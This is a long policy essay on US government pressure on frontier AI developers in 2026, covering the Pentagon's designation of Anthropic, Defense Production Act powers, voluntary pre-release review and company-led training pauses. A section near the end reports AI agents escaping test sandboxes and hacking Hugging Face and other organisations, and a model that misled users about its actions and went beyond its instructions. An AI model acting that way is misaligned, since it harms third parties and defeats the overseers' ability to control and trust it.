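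On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a future version to refuse tasks the contract allowed. In the majority's view, the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

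Henderson's argument seems stronger than the majority's. Anthropic had written its limits into a contract and argued about them for months, whereas saboteurs hide what they do. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before using it, which should catch many unwelcome changes. The majority still has some reason to worry, because developers shape what a model will refuse when they train it, and testing might miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations.

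On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

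The court had announced no decision by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can use it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

If Hegseth had carried out his DPA threat, he would probably have used Title I, which contains two powers. Under the priority power, the government can require a company to accept its order and fill it before other customers' orders. According to AP, the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the Act to keep gas and electricity flowing to California's utilities during an energy crisis, and officials used it after Hurricane Maria in 2017 to speed up deliveries of food and bottled water. Under the allocation power, the president can direct who gets materials, services and facilities, and for what purpose.

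Title III provides the loans and other funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020. Title VII provides the antitrust protection and also lets the government demand information from companies.

The original Act also let the president requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president therefore could not use the Act today to take over a data centre.

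Most of what remains of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30 and later to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the latest stopgap funding law, moves the expiration date to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law took effect in early September.

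On that timetable, Titles I and III and the information power were still in force in early December but were due to expire within days. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. The antitrust protection is one of four provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

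A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. A president who wanted to use Title I on AI could probably meet the new condition by declaring an emergency.

### Whether the Act can order less

Hegseth wanted more from Anthropic, and Congress wrote the Act to get more from industry, whereas a pause would require a company to do less. The Act's wording supports a pause better than its history does. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent he thinks necessary for national defence. The Commerce Department's regulations under Title I provide for allocation orders that require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert facilities from one purpose to another. In April 2020 the Federal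 Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval, so that American hospitals would have more of them.

A president could try the same with computing power. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company for a training run. The Pentagon could place a priority order for that capacity, and the cloud company would have to serve the Pentagon first. The run would shrink or stop, and no official would have to prove the model was dangerous. With an allocation order, the government could reserve the capacity before placing any particular contract.

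The government would need a use for the chips. A priority order is a purchase, so taxpayers would pay for the capacity. If it sat idle, the developer could argue in court that the order was really a ban on training. The developer might also move its training run to another cloud company. To prevent that, officials would have to reserve most of the suitable chips in the country, including many that serve hospitals, banks and the government.

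Congress also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a requirement for using Title I generally, but the statute applies it to controlling "the general distribution of any material in the marketplace", so an order to one company about one data centre might not need it. The government could probably show that advanced chips are scarce, but it would find it harder to show that the shortage was preventing defence work from being done.

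Officials could instead argue that stopping the run serves national defence. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which a model that could break into power grids would threaten. This is the most direct argument for a stop order, and it would allow the government to leave the chips idle. But it would turn a law for allocating scarce goods into a power to ban almost anything the president considers dangerous. The Supreme Court had just refused to read a power to impose tariffs into an emergency statute, and it would probably want clearer wording than the Act's before accepting a power this broad.

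Legal experts disagree about how far the Act's powers extend, though recently they have mostly argued about using it to make companies supply more. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, called it one of the government's "most powerful and adaptable" industrial policy tools. But he told AP that no administration had used it to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. His caution is closer to Ball and Frazier's doubts about compulsory testing than to LawAI's more hopeful view of the Act.

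*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for making the Act a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. If so, presidents have stretched the Act before and might do so again. But Grabow is objecting to subsidies, which give the companies receiving them little reason to sue, whereas a developer ordered to stop would have strong reason to do so.

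The government could probably use the Act to delay a particular training run for some weeks, especially if the Pentagon really needs the computing power, but the Act is a poor basis for an open-ended halt across the industry.

### The 2023 order to report training runs

The federal government has used the DPA on AI developers once, to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Act to make developers tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training run that would use more than 10^26 computing operations. No model known at the time had used that much. Developers also had to report how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and size.

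The order called for developers to report training runs before they began, which is information a government would need to stop one. But it did not require developers to wait for a reply, or to change their plans if the tests went badly.

President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalised it. Biden had created the reporting requirement without a vote in Congress, so Trump could end it without one. A pause ordered by a president under the DPA would be just as easy to cancel, even if every company had complied.

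### Punishing a company for holding back

The administration's main leverage in this dispute came from contracts. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected to lose several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

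Anthropic kept both limits anyway. On November 19 it raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors knew about the ban when they bought the shares. The next day, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

This was a weaker test than it looks, because Lin had suspended the broadest restrictions within a month. A ban that drove away every defence contractor might have forced Anthropic to give in. But losing government contracts alone is unlikely to make a developer with large commercial revenue abandon something it cares about, and the same would apply if a government were trying to buy or force a pause. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and a competitor benefited from the pressure on Anthropic when OpenAI announced its own deal within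 hours of the break. A government that used contracts to obtain a pause would have to set the same terms for every developer.

Anthropic's refusal concerned two uses of a finished model, and the company kept developing new models throughout. But the dispute is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will push companies towards caution. The same administration took Fable 5 offline in June because it feared that foreign adversaries would misuse it, yet it punished Anthropic for restraint that limited the American military. A pause in training would keep some capabilities from rivals but would also limit the military, and officials who expect the next model to help them in a war have a strong reason to oppose it.

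Developers may also face legal consequences for being cautious. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon can treat a developer's safety restrictions as a supply-chain risk even if the developer's motives are honest. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank has gone further, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the ban. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members fear similar treatment.

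A government might use the DPA to force a company to end a voluntary pause. Dodge and others told AP that a company can resist a priority order for something it doesn't already produce, so an order to train a new model would be open to challenge. A company that had stopped selling a finished model would have a weaker case for resisting. If a company had built a model and kept it for internal use, the two sides could argue over whether a product nobody can buy counts as one the company already supplies.

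## Voluntary model review under White House pressure

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. Administration officials had requested the limit, but no agency had ordered it. At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks under a Commerce Department order. The officials had no statutory authority for their request, only a review process that President Trump had announced as voluntary earlier that month and that agencies had not yet designed.

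### The June 2 order, step by step

Trump nearly signed a stronger version. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected a draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, cut this to 30 days.

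The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, works with other agencies to create a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's hacking and cyberdefence abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
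2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

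The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so a developer that follows every step could keep a model from the public for much longer than a month. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review.

Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that developers keep control over when they release models and that the government gets no veto.

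The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what officials can do under this part of the order, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. So Commerce did not violate the order when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later. The order also bars anyone from enforcing it in court, so a developer that thinks the review has become compulsory can't sue based on Trump's promise.

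Lawyers advising developers doubted that the review would stay optional in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, but that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity help or become trusted partners. WilmerHale expects the voluntary terms to appear in procurement standards and contracts over time.

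### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

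OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, is vaguer about the government's role. It describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Altman calls extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objects to "the government picking the customers", which suggests that officials had a say in who got access.

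Officials were mainly concerned about the cyber abilities of Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found bugs in the Firefox browser and in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level on its internal risk scale. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because such tests can't capture every way people might use a model. Roytburg and Nolan report that the company planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, so it might have needed some of the delay anyway.

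OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began and eight days after Fable 5 came back. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes it as the first American frontier model to go through a federal review and get clearance for release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran the review, and Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the review made the models.

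OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's shutdown, and there are no reports that officials threatened it. But officials hardly needed threats to exert informal pressure, because OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic declined a request. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It apparently thought that refusing would delay the wider release longer than agreeing would.

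The request delayed only the public release. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that officials asked it to stop training or stop using the models internally.

OpenAI warned that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. By October the process looked fairly permanent. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, citing unnamed sources, that the government had by then reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, although Trump's June order gave it only a consulting role.

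### A framework that only some companies have seen

Agencies had until August 1 to design the benchmark and the voluntary process. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Officials also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

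The White House had still not released it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and lists some things outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether a developer in the scheme may still share models with foreign governments. Whether sharing is allowed directly affects Britain, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers.

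There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold, and detailed tests of hacking ability might help attackers. But the government could publish the deadlines, name the officials responsible and explain how to contest a decision without revealing the questions.

Secrecy also favours the companies included in the White House's preview of the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. They arguably most need to see the rules, since they cannot recall weights once published. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

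### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's next step was a public promise by the companies. On September 29 he met the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI at the White House, and they signed a one-page accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists the four things each company undertook to have:

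- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord covers more of the development process than the June order. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the monitoring takes place "during training and deployment" and covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. A board committee that received an alarming report could halt a training run, but the accord does not require it to, and there is no agreed danger level at which a company must stop.

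Trump called the promises "morally binding". NDTV Profit notes that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies added on December 3. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up the internal team by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by that date too. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Semafor reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

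Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and other officials argue that audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary regulation. Investors and regulators could indeed sue a listed company that falsely told investors an auditor had approved its controls. But securities law mostly punishes companies for misleading investors, not for taking risks, so a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous training run and then carried on might face no penalty.

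On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton heads it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its other leaders are Kupor, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson. All of them report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

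Trump announced the Force in a social media post, so it has no statutory power to give developers orders. Curi expects it to spend 120 days preparing recommendations. But its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers or competing unfairly, and Michael wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic.

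Michael made the threat explicit in October, when he promised to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so Michael would need Lutnick's help to use them, and they are a poor tool for stopping training. Still, a developer that receives a request from the Force now knows how one of the Force's leaders plans to respond to a refusal.

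### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

Officials may criticise a company, warn it about dangers and ask it to change its plans, but they break the law if they threaten it with official punishment to make it suppress someone's speech. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent a distributor lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded the distributor that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done about the listed books. The distributor withdrew them, and the Court held that the commission's pressure was unconstitutional censorship even though no one had formally banned the books.

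The Court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the case about New York's financial regulator and the gun group's insurers. Such cases can be hard to bring, as *Murthy v. Missouri* showed a few weeks later. Biden administration officials had repeatedly urged social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. Two states and five users sued, but the Court dismissed their claims 6–3 because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of particular posts, or that the government was likely to cause more removals. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

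In all three cases, the companies under pressure had to keep dealing with the government, and they left it to others to sue. Publishers challenged the Rhode Island commission, the gun group challenged the regulator, and users and states challenged the Biden officials.

A customer who was denied GPT-5.6 in June could have proved the government's role more easily than the users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI publicly said it limited the release at officials' request. But the customer would still have needed evidence of a threat, which Michael's interview might help provide in a future case. The customer would also have had to persuade a court that keeping a model from the public suppresses speech. That question is unsettled, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not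 weights count as speech.

If a court decided that releasing a model was not speech, a developer could still argue that officials were threatening to use export law for a purpose Congress never approved. The developer would probably have to wait until officials used the law that way, because a threat in an interview is not the kind of final decision with legal consequences that courts generally require before they review a federal agency's actions.

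Timing also discourages lawsuits. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, Judge Lin suspended the measures it challenged 17 days later, which is very fast for a federal court. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Even if OpenAI had won just as quickly, its model would already have been on sale, and the company would have needed the same officials' cooperation for its next one. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, and a fight with the government would have been awkward to explain to investors.

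A company that won a lawsuit might not collect much money either. The Supreme Court revived the gun group's case, but an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but over formal measures that it expected to cost billions of dollars. This suggests that informal pressure has limits. A developer will probably accept a two-week delay to stay on good terms with officials. It would have much more reason to fight a request to stop training for a year, and officials would then need a law to back them up.

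### The administration's case for speed, and its critics

The administration does not want a general slowdown. Trump began the June order by crediting American leadership in AI to innovation that his government refuses to "stifle" with burdensome regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, he signed a memorandum three days later telling the national security agencies to develop and use AI faster. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the September accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

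Kupor gave the fullest defence of this position in his interview with Curi. He argued that AI changes so fast that rules based on today's knowledge would soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. He also said everyone in the administration agrees on the need "to win", a goal that rivalry with China makes more urgent. Sacks and Michael also worry that new regulation or a slowdown would reduce the competition that frontier companies face.

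Kupor's argument works well against a law that fixes technical thresholds for years, but less well against one that lets an agency judge each new model, which is close to what Commerce already does without a law. The administration is also less united than he suggests. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael remain sceptical. Officials who disagree about regulation can still agree to hold back one model with alarming hacking abilities for a few weeks, but they seem much less likely to agree to ask every developer to stop training.

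Some critics think the government already has too much unaccountable power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were repurposing existing laws into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, complained of an informal regime with no consistent rules, firm limits or public transparency. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company has no good way to show that officials favoured a competitor. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's treatment suggests the government was not singling out Anthropic, but OpenAI got a request and a private negotiation, while Anthropic got a letter threatening criminal penalties.

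The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It allowed a state to review films before cinemas showed them, but only if the censor decided within a short fixed period and, to ban a film, went to court itself and proved its case. Similar rules for AI would let the government block a dangerous release while requiring officials to justify a long delay. A security agency might object that a judge cannot weigh classified test results quickly, though federal judges handle classified evidence in other cases.

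Other critics think the government controls too little. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to the accord by saying Trump was not serious about the risks of AI. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The leading companies have cooperated so far, so the scope and length of the review are more pressing concerns. Reviewers who test for hacking skills just before release may learn little about what the developer has done with the model internally in the months before.

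These complaints are compatible, because the current process can be arbitrary for a company waiting to sell a product and still do nothing about a risky training run. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends executive reforms for now, followed by legislation from Congress so that the rules also bind the next administration.

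## The AI companies' own slowdown, its costs and antitrust law

The US government's interventions in 2026 held back releases but did not restrict training. Two companies went further without any official ordering them to. In September OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, and in November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next one. Both complained that it is hard to slow down alone and asked for limits that would also apply to their competitors. A government that wanted a pause would therefore be dealing with developers who are already partly willing, but only on certain terms.

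### From the Hugging Face attack to a halt in training

In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into its computers. On July 21 OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that several models had escaped a closed test environment during a security evaluation, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to achieve the goal OpenAI had set them. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards but does not seem to have stopped training then.

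Other developers soon disclosed their own incidents, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google reported that their models had also broken into other companies' systems during security tests.

OpenAI's pause followed a smaller breach. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to train without live internet access reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and retested its defences, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. On September 28 it also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model was too willing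 to mislead users about what it had done and to go beyond its instructions, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training and much internal use within about a week of the breach, without having to prove to anyone that the danger was real. But it also set the conditions for restarting and decided itself when it had met them. In a November statement, OpenAI said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it did not give a figure or say how long the pause had lasted.

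### The call to pace

The idea of slowing down together had been circulating since the summer. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full.

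Amodei went further on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

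- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

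Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once, but he did not propose halting training.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

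Most of these replies offered support without committing to much. Altman's promise on evaluators was the only specific commitment, and Musk's version of pacing would not restrict training or internal use. The legal help Amodei wanted would have to come from President Trump's government, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### What Anthropic stopped in November

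On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced measures of its own in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But the measures included temporary stops at every stage of development:

- **Training.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then.
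- **Internal use.** For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- **Release.** Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It also began setting up computing systems that should make its model weights harder to steal. Customers hardly noticed the slowdown because the updated versions of Fable and Mythos, released on November 9, stayed on sale.

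The six-week training delay probably gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, so the run should start with better methods than it would have had in November.

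Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model slightly differently and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the paper's 126-day estimate is for a 60-day wait. During any such wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

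These numbers come from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and nothing he announced in November would add nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

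Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26 that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would expose it to lawsuits. Embedded evaluators could check the next delay directly if companies let them see enough. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs have so far given evaluators less access than a full employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

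OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before they pass each capability threshold. It also complained that it has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI relies on agreement between the labs and leaves open who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

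### Why companies that want a pause may still carry on

A simple game shows why that difference matters. Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause training for six months. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety.

| No rule | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
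| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. So whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the government fines any company that continues, and that the fine costs the company 3.

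| With a fine of 3 | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| **A continues** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Pausing is now the better choice whatever the other company does. With these numbers, any fine above 2 is enough, provided the companies expect to pay it. If they think the regulator would catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be above 4. If the fine is between 1 and 2 and the companies are sure they would have to pay it, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Reliable inspectors could create that trust without a bigger fine.

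Unlike A and B, real companies make this choice repeatedly, so a company that sees a rival resume can resume too, which makes cheating less attractive. Anthropic also delayed its training unilaterally, contrary to what one would expect from the first table. Perhaps the six-week delay did it little harm, or perhaps the company gained something the table leaves out. Amodei claims that responsible practices attract good recruits and that competitors then copy those practices.

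An American fine would not reach a Chinese developer, which is a bigger problem. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A joint American pause of six weeks would use up a modest part of that lead, and a year's pause could use up all of it.

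### What six weeks could cost

A six-week halt in growth could reduce Anthropic's quarterly revenue by roughly $4 billion. Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the quarter before. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks (1.47^(6/13) ≈ 1.19). If growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the old rate, revenue would be about 16% below its previous trend (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84). That trend implies revenue of $25 billion in the next quarter, and 16% of a quarter that size is about $4 billion.

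The 16% estimate is probably too high for the November delay. It assumes that growth is smooth, that the pause stops all of it at once, and that the company never catches up, none of which is quite right. Growth had already slowed sharply, from about 144% in the previous quarter, and if it slowed again to 25%, the gap would be about 10%. A delay in pretraining also leaves the existing models on sale, so the company loses money mainly later, if its next product arrives late.

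The estimate could be too low for a longer solo pause, because customers may leave for a competitor with a better model. In a joint pause, they would have no better model to switch to, so the same six weeks should cost each company less. That is another reason for a developer to prefer a rule that binds everyone.

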